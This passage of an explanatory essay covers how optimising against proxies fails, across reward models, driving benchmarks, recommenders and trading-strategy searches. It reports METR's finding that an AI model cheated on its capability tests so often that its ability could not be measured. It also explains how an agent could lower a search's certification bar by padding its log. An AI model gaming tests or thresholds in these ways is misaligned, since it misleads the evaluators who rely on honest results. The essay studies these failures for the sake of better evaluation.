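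This penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the tuned model gives an answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points once in every 1,000 answers. That raises its average score by 1 point and leaves the other 999 answers unchanged. If the original model had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving such an answer, the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence would be about 500, and the penalty would rule the change out. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can raise its score with little KL divergence and without giving better answers, but whether training finds such a change depends on how the training proceeds.

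They also examined two open reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because they measured the distribution of the scores, not of the errors. They acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of the goal.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* describes a simulation in which the recommender with the highest score did badly on the real goal, even though score and goal were highly correlated. The recommender adjusts its suggestions according to a user's replies, and the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The score is calculated as if tastes drift more slowly than they do. Across the range of possible recommenders, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions, the one with the highest score achieved 986 on the goal, compared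 with 56,539 for the best version. Because the score is based on a wrong model of the user, this is also an example of an unfaithful simulator, but selection exploits both kinds of error in the same way.

### How far to tune against a reward model

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the rise and fall of true quality in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so a large reward model stood in for people. It supplied preferences for training smaller reward models, and the researchers tuned language models against these. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R the gain according to the large reward model. The results fitted two formulas:

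- picking the best of *n* answers: R = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula based on searches of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave better results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fitted methods that tune a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

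Neither study gives a clear rule for how far to tune with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The limit from M has a simple explanation. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the data can at best identify the best of those, and the maximum of N normal draws grows like √(2 ln N). Tuning beyond a divergence of about ln M therefore risks fitting the reward model's errors with no further gain available.

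Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that depends on M, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people, and the tuning used reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of ln M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain when the preferences were noise-free, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they were noisy. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about as well.

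If the gain is proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, and the experiment had no human raters. The researchers also used the large reward model's scores to locate each peak. A developer who wants to please real people would have to pay for more human ratings to find the peak this way.

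### Driving like the recording and driving well

Researchers often score a self-driving planner by how closely its predicted path matches the path a human driver took in a recording. This is an *open-loop* test, because the planner's choices never affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its errors affect the situations it has to handle next.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares open-loop and closed-loop scores on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop score rewards progress and comfort and penalises collisions and leaving the road.

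| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| IDM (simple rules) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with simulated alternatives) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned corrections) | 84 | 92 |

In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, which lowered its open-loop score but not its closed-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

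The open-loop score depends little on how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score without changing how the simulated car drove. It corrects only the part of PDM-Closed's path more than two seconds ahead, and the car uses only the first two seconds before the planner issues a new path.

The closed-loop score has weaknesses too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, notes that the other simulated cars follow rules similar to IDM's, which may favour IDM. But IDM scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths, so this similarity doesn't explain its lead over most of the learned planners. PDM-Closed has a clearer advantage, because it chooses between possible paths with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's.

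More recent open-loop tests score safety and progress instead of distance from the human path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score for seven planners, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero. For eight planners, a composite of collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for collision avoidance alone. SafeDrive, the safest planner in the open-loop test, ranked third on the composite but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly.

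Bench2Drive's scores can also mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines its comfort score, the share of one-second segments without harsh movement. A stationary car passes every segment, and across eight models the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. Scoring comfort per metre driven instead reduced the correlation to 0.06.

They also found that the benchmark's default software sometimes replaced a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When they turned this off on ten routes, the driving score of one model, UniAD, fell from 53 to 20, while another, VAD, stayed at 52. A car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at constant speed scored 49. UniAD already ranked last of Wang and colleagues' eight planners, so lowering its score would not change their rank correlation, but the same fault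 may have affected other planners' ranks.

### Offline gains that customers do not notice

Online shops and travel sites use recommender and ranking models to choose what to show each visitor. Developers usually compare new versions on logs of past behaviour and then run an *A/B test*, which assigns visitors to versions at random. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) summarises lessons from about 150 customer-facing models at the travel site Booking.com, including that improving a model's performance does not necessarily improve the business. For example, a ranking model could become better at predicting which hotel a visitor will click on without producing any more bookings.

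Some offline measures predict live results, and a company can test which ones. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran such a test at OTTO, a German online shop. They used one model to serve several groups of visitors, with a different balance of offline measures for each group. They found significant links between offline measures and live clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. Those links apply to OTTO's shop and the range of models tested, so a search that moves well outside that range would need a new test.

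A live A/B test can also pick the wrong version. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that this can happen more often than in an offline comparison, even though the live test estimates each version's performance more accurately. In an A/B test, each version has different visitors, so the two estimates have separate random errors. An offline comparison scores both versions on the same log, so many of the errors cancel when the two scores are compared.

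Suppose one version is truly better by 1 point. If a live test measures each version with an independent error of 2 points, it picks the worse version 36 per cent of the time. If an offline test runs both versions on the same data, with errors of 3 points that have a correlation of 0.9, it picks the worse one only 23 per cent of the time. This advantage depends on the offline test measuring the right thing. If better click prediction doesn't increase bookings, testing on the same data only makes the designer more certain of the wrong choice.

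### When the system under test acts on the measure

An AI system can also raise its score by breaking the rules of the test, which makes its result hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert would need, and estimates the horizon from a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success.

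METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same test software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
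| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes a task within the rules, which is closest to what a user wants. But it may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. If the model cheats most on tasks it cannot otherwise do, discarding the attempts where it cheated makes it look more capable than it is.

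Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. After METR (2026) expanded its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so losing a few of them makes the top of the curve very uncertain. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to score the cheating. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result depends partly on the test's design.

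METR therefore relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems on software and research tasks. Part of that evidence came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Remedies, and when a proxy is good enough

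A designer can stop in time without knowing the angle θ if she can occasionally measure the goal itself. The robot's designer could weigh the dirt collected by a few of the controllers from her search. She would find 1,200 grams at 1,300 square metres, 2,400 grams at 2,600 and 2,200 grams at 2,800, so she would know that the search had gone too far. If each weighing is noisy, she needs several nights per controller, or she may mistake a lucky night for the peak.

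A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour needs no such measurements, but it only limits how far the controller moves and doesn't ensure that the movement is useful. In the 2022 experiments with reward models, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the true reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than picking the best of several answers, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for another.

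Using several measures makes it harder for a controller to score well by exploiting a fault in one of them. In a plain average, though, a large gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. The driving composite avoids this by multiplying in the scores for collisions and staying on the road, so a serious failure on either brings the whole score close to zero. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation, though one of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that it did not eliminate the problem. A controller can still score well by exploiting a fault that all the measures share. For example, if the designer added the robot's working hours to its area score, the robot that sweeps all night would still score highest.

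One objection to these precautions is that proxies usually work well enough. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell. Language models tuned against a reward model improve before they get worse, and the robot tuned on area still removes 2,000 grams more than an idle one. When a fall would do little harm and be easy to notice, an early stop that gives up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward can do more harm than the problem it prevents.

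The objection is weaker when a new search is much stronger than those used to check the proxy. The correlation of 0.90 for driving comes from eight published planners, so it does not show what would happen after tuning thousands of planners on the composite. A designer can find out by measuring the goal directly for the highest-scoring controllers and repeating this whenever she runs a stronger search.

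## Correcting a result for the search that produced it

A designer who has logged her search can use deflation, which means estimating how high the best score would be by luck alone and requiring the winner to beat that estimate. Deflation needs no new data or better simulator, but it corrects only for S − S̄, the luck in the winning score.

The econometrician Halbert White published an early test of this kind, the Reality Check, in 2000. It subtracts each strategy's average return from that strategy's returns, so that every strategy in the search averages zero. It then draws blocks of days at random, using the same days for all the strategies, and records the best score. Thousands of repetitions show how high the best score can be by luck, and the designer compares the real winner's score with these results.

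### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a formula that corrects for two sources of inflated results: picking the best of many trials, and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. Let SR be the winner's Sharpe ratio per return period, before annualizing, and T the number of returns. Let γ₃ be their skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and γ₄ their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are common. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

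DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) × SR² / 4) ),

with SR₀ = √V × K(N).

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all N trials, and K(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. SR₀ therefore estimates the best ratio that luck alone would produce. The other terms convert the winner's lead over SR₀ into standard errors, and Φ converts that into a number between 0 and 1. The usual requirement is 0.95, or a lead of about 1.64 standard errors. For daily returns that are close to normal, the formula is approximately Φ((SR − SR₀) × √*y*), where the ratios are annual and *y* is the number of years of data.

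In Gencay's search for strategies among 453 American shares, an agent running on GPT-4.1 proposed a hundred strategies, and the log reached 102 trials. The winning strategy bet against recent price moves, using a standard momentum indicator and unusual trading volume, and re-ranked the shares monthly. Its Sharpe ratio on the five-year design window was 1.69. The threshold was 1.21, which implies that the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The winner exceeded the threshold by (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 ≈ 1.07 standard errors. Its deflated score was 0.86, which was too low to pass, and it would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95.

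A score of 0.86 means that a strategy with a true ratio of exactly 1.21 would show a ratio below 1.69 in 86 per cent of five-year backtests. It does not mean that the strategy has an 86 per cent chance of being good.

The 0.95 requirement is also stricter than an ordinary 5 per cent test. The best of 102 independent worthless strategies, with the same spread of scores, would reach 1.69 in about 2 per cent of searches and 1.95 in about 0.2 per cent. A simple correction for 102 trials would therefore have passed this strategy. The deflated ratio rejects it because the threshold is already the score that the best of the worthless strategies would typically reach, and the 0.95 requirement adds a margin for error above that.

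The strategy's ratio then fell to 0.18 on the four-year holdout, which Gencay takes as support for rejecting it. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the holdout is too short to show that the strategy was worthless.

The same record can pass or fail depending on how the designer found it. Buying and holding the shares had a design ratio of 1.15. It scores 0.45 against the agent's threshold of 1.21. If the designer had chosen it in advance as her only trial, the threshold would be zero and the score 0.99. The formula therefore gives a higher score to a designer who states one hypothesis before looking at the data, provided she tried no others.

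The threshold also depends on what counts as a trial. Da Costa and Gebbie (2020), in *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading*, point out that the formula requires the number of independent trials, which is hard to determine. They estimated it by grouping similar strategies into clusters. Gencay instead counted every recorded trial, including near-copies, which makes the test harder to pass.

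### The probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) instead measure how often the candidate that does best on one part of the data ranks in the bottom half on another part. They were dissatisfied with ordinary holdouts, partly because the conclusion can depend on which period is held out. Their method uses all the data for both choosing candidates and checking them.

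1. Put the returns of all N candidates side by side and cut the period into an even number of blocks. Gencay used 16.
2. List every way to assign half the blocks to choosing and the other half to checking. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.
3. For each split, find the candidate with the best score on the choosing half.
4. Rank that candidate among all N on the checking half, with 1 as the worst. fynance's *pbo*, the documentation of a software library that implements the method, divides this rank by N + 1 to get a relative rank ω between 0 and 1.
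5. Calculate λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative if the candidate finished in the bottom half.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) is the share of splits in which λ is zero or negative. If all the candidates are worthless and independent, the winner's later rank is random, so the PBO averages about 0.5 over many searches.

This invented example has four strategies and four quarterly blocks. The figures are returns in per cent, and the score is their sum.

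| Strategy | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

There are six ways to choose two quarters out of four. In the three that include the first quarter, A wins and then comes last in the other two quarters. In the remaining three, B wins and then comes second. The PBO is 3/6, or 0.5. Strategy A has the best annual return only because of a single quarter.

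In Gencay's search of 102 trials, the PBO was only 0.01, although the winner's ratio later fell from 1.69 to 0.18. The PBO failed to reflect this for two reasons. First, it depends on ranks, not profits. Subtracting 5 points from every quarterly return in the table would make all four strategies lose money but leave their ranks and the PBO unchanged. Most of the agent's candidates were losing strategies, so the winner could stay ahead of them without being very good. Second, all 12,870 splits came from the design window, 2017–2021. A strategy that suited the market throughout those five years would rank well in nearly every split, even if it stopped working in 2022.

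Gencay's other searches had different results.

| Search | Best Sharpe ratio on the design window | The same strategy on the holdout | PBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 453 shares | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, the same shares | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1, 39 exchange-traded funds | 0.37 | −0.23 | 0.80 |

In the search among funds, the high PBO correctly indicated overfitting before anyone opened the holdout. But that search had only 20 trials, and Gencay describes the PBO as coarse with so few candidates.

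The deflated ratio may also reject strategies that would have made money. Gencay repeated a smaller search five times on the shares, with 18 trials each. All five winners were profitable on the holdout, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but their deflated scores were only 0.15 to 0.29. The five runs chose similar strategies and covered the same four years, so they are closer to one success than to five. Buying and holding the shares gave a ratio of 0.60 over the same period.

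### How a search can lower its own threshold

Researchers apply these corrections after the search ends. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), by the same researcher, moves the deflation threshold into the search itself. Both papers are preprints, and their only author is an independent researcher.

After every trial, the program recalculates the threshold, or bar, from the log so far:

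B = √V × K(N).

A new candidate becomes the leader only if it beats the current leader and its score is above the bar. When the search ends, the program checks the leader against the final bar. If the leader fails, the program reports that it found no strategy worth certifying.

The bar now depends on later trials, which creates a loophole that Gençay calls *variance dilution*. Suppose the log contains N trials, and the next one scores exactly the average. The sum of squared deviations does not change, but the program now divides it by N instead of N − 1. This multiplies the variance by (N − 1)/N and lowers its square root by a fraction of about 1/(2N).

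The extra trial also raises K(N), but by less. For large N, K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), whose logarithm rises by about 1/(2N ln N) when N increases by one. Adding the two effects gives

change in ln B ≈ −1/(2N) + 1/(2N ln N) = −(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N).

This is negative whenever N is larger than *e*, or about 2.7. At N = 50, the bar falls by about 0.7 per cent.

The effect builds up over many trials. Suppose a search accepted a leader with a score of 1.10 early on, and after 50 trials the bar has risen to 1.20. If the search stopped there, the leader would fail the final check. After 30 more trials with exactly average scores, the bar would be about 1.02 and the leader would pass, although those trials gave no new information about it.

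More generally, a trial that is *d* standard deviations from the average changes ln B by about (*d*² − 1 + 1/ln N) / (2N). At N = 50, any trial within about 0.86 standard deviations of the average lowers the bar, and about 61 per cent of normally distributed scores fall in that range. In a search that samples freely, occasional extreme scores raise the bar by more than these trials lower it, so it rises on average. The bar falls in a search that keeps producing mediocre variations, because few of its scores are extreme.

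Gençay tested two defences. The first is a *variance floor*, a minimum value for V that the researcher sets before the search. Gençay set it at 0.12 based on earlier searches, and this keeps the bar at about 0.88 or higher after 100 trials. The second is a *high-water mark*, a rule that the bar can rise but never fall. This rule removes the benefit of padding the log, but it also makes the test stricter. Once a search has a leader, there is still some reason to avoid bold candidates, because one extreme score could raise the bar permanently and disqualify the leader.

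To measure the loophole, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average trials into each, starting at trial 30. The bar fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio without a defence and by 0.05 with the variance floor. It did not fall with the high-water mark. The program then accepted a new leader in four of the 12 searches without a defence, and in one search with either defence.

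This shows that padding works, but not that language models do it on their own. Another experiment compared agents that saw the bar with agents that did not. When the bar could fall, 69 per cent of the candidates from agents that saw it were near-copies of earlier ones, against 65 per cent from the others. With a high-water mark, the figure was 64 per cent. The direction fits the theory, but each figure is the median of three runs, and the difference almost disappears under other definitions of a near-copy.

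### What the searches with a threshold reported

Gençay fixed the rules in advance and ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, nearly all limited to a hundred candidates. The program applied the bar during 37 of the searches and certified nothing in 36 of them. The other 16 searches had no bar, and all of them reported a strategy. On the holdout, the 95 per cent confidence interval for every selected strategy, including the certified one, contained zero. The certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

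The contrast between 36 refusals and 16 reports is less informative than it looks, because a search without a bar always reports its best candidate. The holdout intervals are wide, typically about ±0.9, so they could easily include zero even for a strategy with a useful edge. The 37 searches were not independent tests, since many used the same shares and years, and the Claude agents often chose identical strategies.

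The more important gap is that Gençay never planted a strategy with a real edge to test whether it would pass the bar. A rough calculation suggests that such a strategy would often fail. If the bar is 1.21, as in the first study, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would exceed it in only about 18 per cent of five-year backtests. The one certification in 37 searches shows that a strategy can pass, but it doesn't measure how many good strategies the bar rejects.

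The same gap affects Gençay's results on stopping early. One rule ended the search once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. The three searches that used it stopped after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search, but they would have missed a good strategy that first appeared at trial 60. None of the three certified a strategy. One of the five full-length searches with the same model and shares did, but the holdout could not confirm its edge, so the results do not show whether stopping early lost anything of value.

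Gençay also estimated how many independent trials these searches contained. The paper gives two sets of figures, because it uses two measures. For about 100 recorded trials, the *Kish effective size* was between 10 and 32, and the *effective rank* was between 6 and 8. The Kish formula is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ̄),

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of trials. The effective rank comes from the eigenvalues of the trials' returns. The two can differ because negative correlations offset positive ones in an average. If one strategy always does the opposite of another, the Kish formula treats their disagreement as extra variety, while the eigenvalue method counts them as a single stream of returns.

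Using an effective count instead of the full one would lower the bar by 0.19 to 0.36. Gençay advises against this during a search, because near-copies would then lower both V and the count. Another reason for caution is that, in the white-noise simulations described earlier, an eigenvalue estimate of the effective count was far too low for some searches and made lucky winners look skilled.

### A fixed error budget for future returns

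All these methods judge a strategy on the data that the search used to find it. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol, PROMOTE, that starts collecting evidence only after the designer has fixed the strategy. It is designed for continuous research, in which an agent keeps proposing strategies and checks their results every day. Most of the researchers work at Ai For Alpha, an investment firm, and the paper has been accepted at a conference on AI in finance.

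When an agent registers a candidate, the protocol stores its exact code and settings and gives it a share π of a fixed error budget. The shares of all candidates, including those registered later, may never add up to more than 1. The candidate then starts with evidence E = 1. After each trading day, the protocol updates it:

new E = old E × (1 + λY).

Y is the day's return after costs, divided by a scale fixed in advance and then limited to between −1 and 1. λ is a bet size between 0 and 1, also fixed before the return is known. With λ = 0.1, a Y of 0.5 raises the evidence by 5 per cent and a Y of −0.5 lowers it by 5 per cent. The protocol averages the results of five bet sizes.

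For a candidate with no edge, E behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, stopping at £20 would give an average of more than £1, which a fair game does not allow. This is Ville's inequality:

P(E ever reaches 1/*u*) ≤ *u*.

The protocol promotes a candidate when its evidence reaches 1/(απ), where α is the acceptable chance of a mistake. A worthless candidate therefore has at most a probability of απ of ever being promoted. Adding up these probabilities gives

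P(any worthless candidate is ever promoted) ≤ Σ απ ≤ α.

Because of the word "ever", the designer can look at the results every day and stop whenever she likes. The candidates may also be correlated, and the agent may use past results to decide what to propose next. It doesn't matter how many versions the agent tried before registering one, because none of those earlier results count as evidence.

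With α at 5 per cent, split equally among 24 candidates, E must reach 480 for each candidate. With a single candidate, it would need to reach only 20. E grows by multiplication, so the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, which is 6.2 for 24 candidates and 3.0 for one. Testing 24 candidates therefore roughly doubles the wait.

Benhamou and colleagues tested the protocol on 24 combinations of assets and calendar rules, such as holding shares around the turn of the month. To create 3,000 histories with no edge, they took real returns from 2015 to 2026 and randomly reversed the direction of each day's returns. Repeated ordinary significance tests promoted at least one worthless candidate in 94.5 per cent of these histories, while PROMOTE did so in none. Trading costs made the candidates' expected returns slightly negative, which helped PROMOTE to avoid mistakes.

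A second simulation had no costs and let an agent choose candidates for their strong past scores. All the candidates were worthless. With ordinary tests, 93 per cent of 3,000 research programmes had at least one false promotion. Giving every candidate the full 5 per cent budget reduced this to 18 per cent, and PROMOTE reduced it to 1.8 per cent.

To test how well PROMOTE detects a real edge, the researchers added an artificial one to a turn-of-the-month strategy. The test covered 2,868 trading sessions, about eleven years.

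| Added return before costs, % a year | Simulations in which PROMOTE detected the edge | Median wait when it did |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0% | – |
| 9.6 | 7.7% | 2,568 sessions (10.2 years) |
| 14.4 | 70.1% | 2,327 sessions (9.2 years) |
| 19.2 | 99.3% | 1,743 sessions (6.9 years) |
| 28.8 | 100% | 1,049 sessions (4.2 years) |

Many investors would welcome an extra 9.6 per cent a year, but PROMOTE would usually fail to detect it even after eleven years. Detection would take less time for a strategy that had steadier returns or traded more often.

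On the real returns, PROMOTE promoted none of the 24 candidates, and the highest evidence value was 1.93. Repeated ordinary tests promoted a rule for trading industry shares in January, but the rule lost 0.9 per cent a year over the whole period. Only two of the 24 candidates had a positive average return after costs, so there was little for PROMOTE to find.

### Unrecorded trials, leakage and fading edges

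A correction can only account for recorded trials. If the search of 102 trials had followed about 900 unrecorded ones with a similar spread of scores, the threshold would rise from 1.21 to about 1.55, and the winner's deflated score would drop from 0.86 to 0.62. Some unrecorded trials happen outside the designer's project. The momentum indicator in the winning strategy, for example, is decades old, and it is in a language model's training data because traders tried many indicators and wrote about the ones they liked.

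PROMOTE avoids this problem for trials before registration, but not for unreported research programmes. If a firm runs 20 independent programmes, each with its own 5 per cent budget, the chance of at least one false promotion could be as high as 64 per cent. An investor who sees only the successful programme cannot correct for the other 19.

These corrections also fail to catch leakage. The deflated ratio passed the planted strategy that had access to the next day's returns, and PROMOTE would promote it too, because every day's return would add to its evidence. Benhamou and colleagues warn that a language model's knowledge of past markets can have the same effect when the protocol runs on historical data. Evidence that starts after registration is free of leakage only if the returns are also new to the model.

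Finally, a strategy can pass every test and then stop working. PROMOTE's evidence accumulates from the day of registration, so a candidate can cross the threshold because of several good years, even after its edge has gone. A nine-year wait makes this more likely, especially if other investors discover the same strategy in the meantime. Benhamou and colleagues suggest that each promotion expire. To renew it, the strategy would have to start again from E = 1, with a new share of the error budget and only new returns.

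## Testing on data from after the corpus, and then live

PROMOTE ignores everything a strategy earned before its registration, so a lucky backtest cannot help the strategy pass. A designer can extend this idea into a series of tests, each closer to live use than the last. One test uses *unseen units*, such as stocks or hospitals that the search did not use. In a *shadow run*, the controller receives live data and records what it would do, but nothing carries out its actions. In a *randomised live trial*, it acts on real users, patients or orders chosen at random, while the old controller handles the rest.

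The table shows which causes of the shortfall each test can expose.

| Test | Luck | Leakage | Simulator error | The world's response | Proxy mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed historical holdout | Yes, if long enough | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Walk-forward test with gaps | Yes, if the test periods are long enough in total | Only overlap between training and test periods | No | No | No |
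| Unseen units over the same dates | Only luck tied to the original units | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Post-corpus holdout | Yes, if long enough | Remembered outcomes, but not every coding error | No | No | No |
| Shadow run | Yes, if long enough | Yes | Only faults such as late data and slow replies | No | No |
| Randomised live trial | Yes, if large enough | Yes | Yes | Only at the scale of the trial | Only if it measures the goal itself |

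The later tests usually cost more, so it makes sense to run the earlier ones first and drop the controllers that fail. Any of these tests becomes a less reliable way to tell whether a good result was luck if the designer revises the controller after seeing the result and repeats the test on the same data.

### Walk-forward testing and the AlgoXpert protocol

In a *walk-forward test*, the designer tunes the controller on one period, tests it on the next, then moves both periods forward and repeats. This imitates live use, in which she would retune every few months, and can show an edge fading.

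Training can use information from the test period even when the dates do not overlap. Suppose the saver tuned her rule on the fund's return over the 20 trading days after each decision. For a decision on the last day of training, that return would cover the first 20 days of the test. A gap of at least 20 trading days between the two periods prevents this.

*AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham, 2026) combines a walk-forward test with a sealed holdout. It applies this protocol to a strategy that trades the US dollar against the Japanese yen on five-minute prices.

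1. On data from 2022 and 2023, keep the settings whose Sharpe ratio is at least 90 per cent of the best one found. Reject any whose results collapse when one setting changes slightly.
2. On data from 2024, run three walk-forward tests. Each has three months of training data, a gap of five days and a test on the rest of the next quarter. At least two of the three must pass.
3. Lock the settings and run the strategy on 2025 with no further tuning.

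A test passed if its Sharpe ratio was at least 2, the largest fall in the account was less than 7 per cent, annual growth was at least 1.5 times that fall, and there were at least five trades a day. The researchers had not calculated trades per day, so the fourth column below shows figures calculated from their trade counts.

| Test period in 2024 | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall | Trades per weekday | Reported result |
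|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April–30 June | 3.81 | 3.6% | 4.3 | Pass |
| 6 July–30 September | 1.36 | 2.9% | 4.6 | Fail |
| 6 October–31 December | 6.20 | 2.3% | 5.1 | Pass |

By this count, only the last period met every condition, and the protocol should have stopped before the 2025 holdout. Nguyen and colleagues' own rule was to treat a missing trade count as an open question, not a pass.

The test periods were also short. A Sharpe ratio measured over one quarter has a standard error of about 2, so a strategy with a true ratio of exactly 2 would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the mark in at least two of three quarters, and a worthless strategy would have about a 7 per cent chance.

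On the 2025 holdout, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34 and a largest fall of 4.2 per cent. A worthless strategy would reach a ratio of 2 in about 2 per cent of one-year tests, so this is better evidence than the quarterly results. But Nguyen and colleagues also ran three other variants on 2025. The variant with the highest ratio on the design window, 2.43, had the lowest on the holdout, 2.19. A designer who now chose the variant with the highest holdout ratio, 2.61, would be using 2025 as part of the search. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between the variants need further testing.

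The holdout test also assumed ideal execution, as the backtest did, with no delays and no allowance for unusually bad prices. The protocol requires a further test with higher costs, but the researchers had not run it. Their figures imply that the account grew by about 12.7 per cent in 2025 over 1,374 trades, or about 0.009 per cent of the account per trade, so extra costs of that size on each trade would have removed the whole profit.

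Execution assumptions can change which strategy looks best as well as how good it looks. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) compares strategies on identical synthetic prices and varies only how their orders fill. The largest change in ranking came in a short, volatile experiment with two assets. Readers cannot judge this risk in many published backtests, since only 47 of the 80 trading systems in Xia and colleagues' survey report explicit transaction costs.

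### A frozen rule on 82 other stocks

A designer who has run out of unused dates can test on unused stocks. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026), a controller receives predictions of stock returns that may be wrong. It chooses among a "Safe" portfolio that ignores the predictions, a "Follow" portfolio that gives more weight to the stocks predicted to do well, and a "Reverse" portfolio that gives those stocks less weight.

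The researchers developed the system on 24 stocks, where a cautious version performed about as well as holding equal amounts of each stock and traded far less. They then fixed the Reverse direction before testing it on 82 other stocks, where it did not beat equal holdings. Afterwards they tried Follow on the same 82 stocks, and it did not beat equal holdings either.

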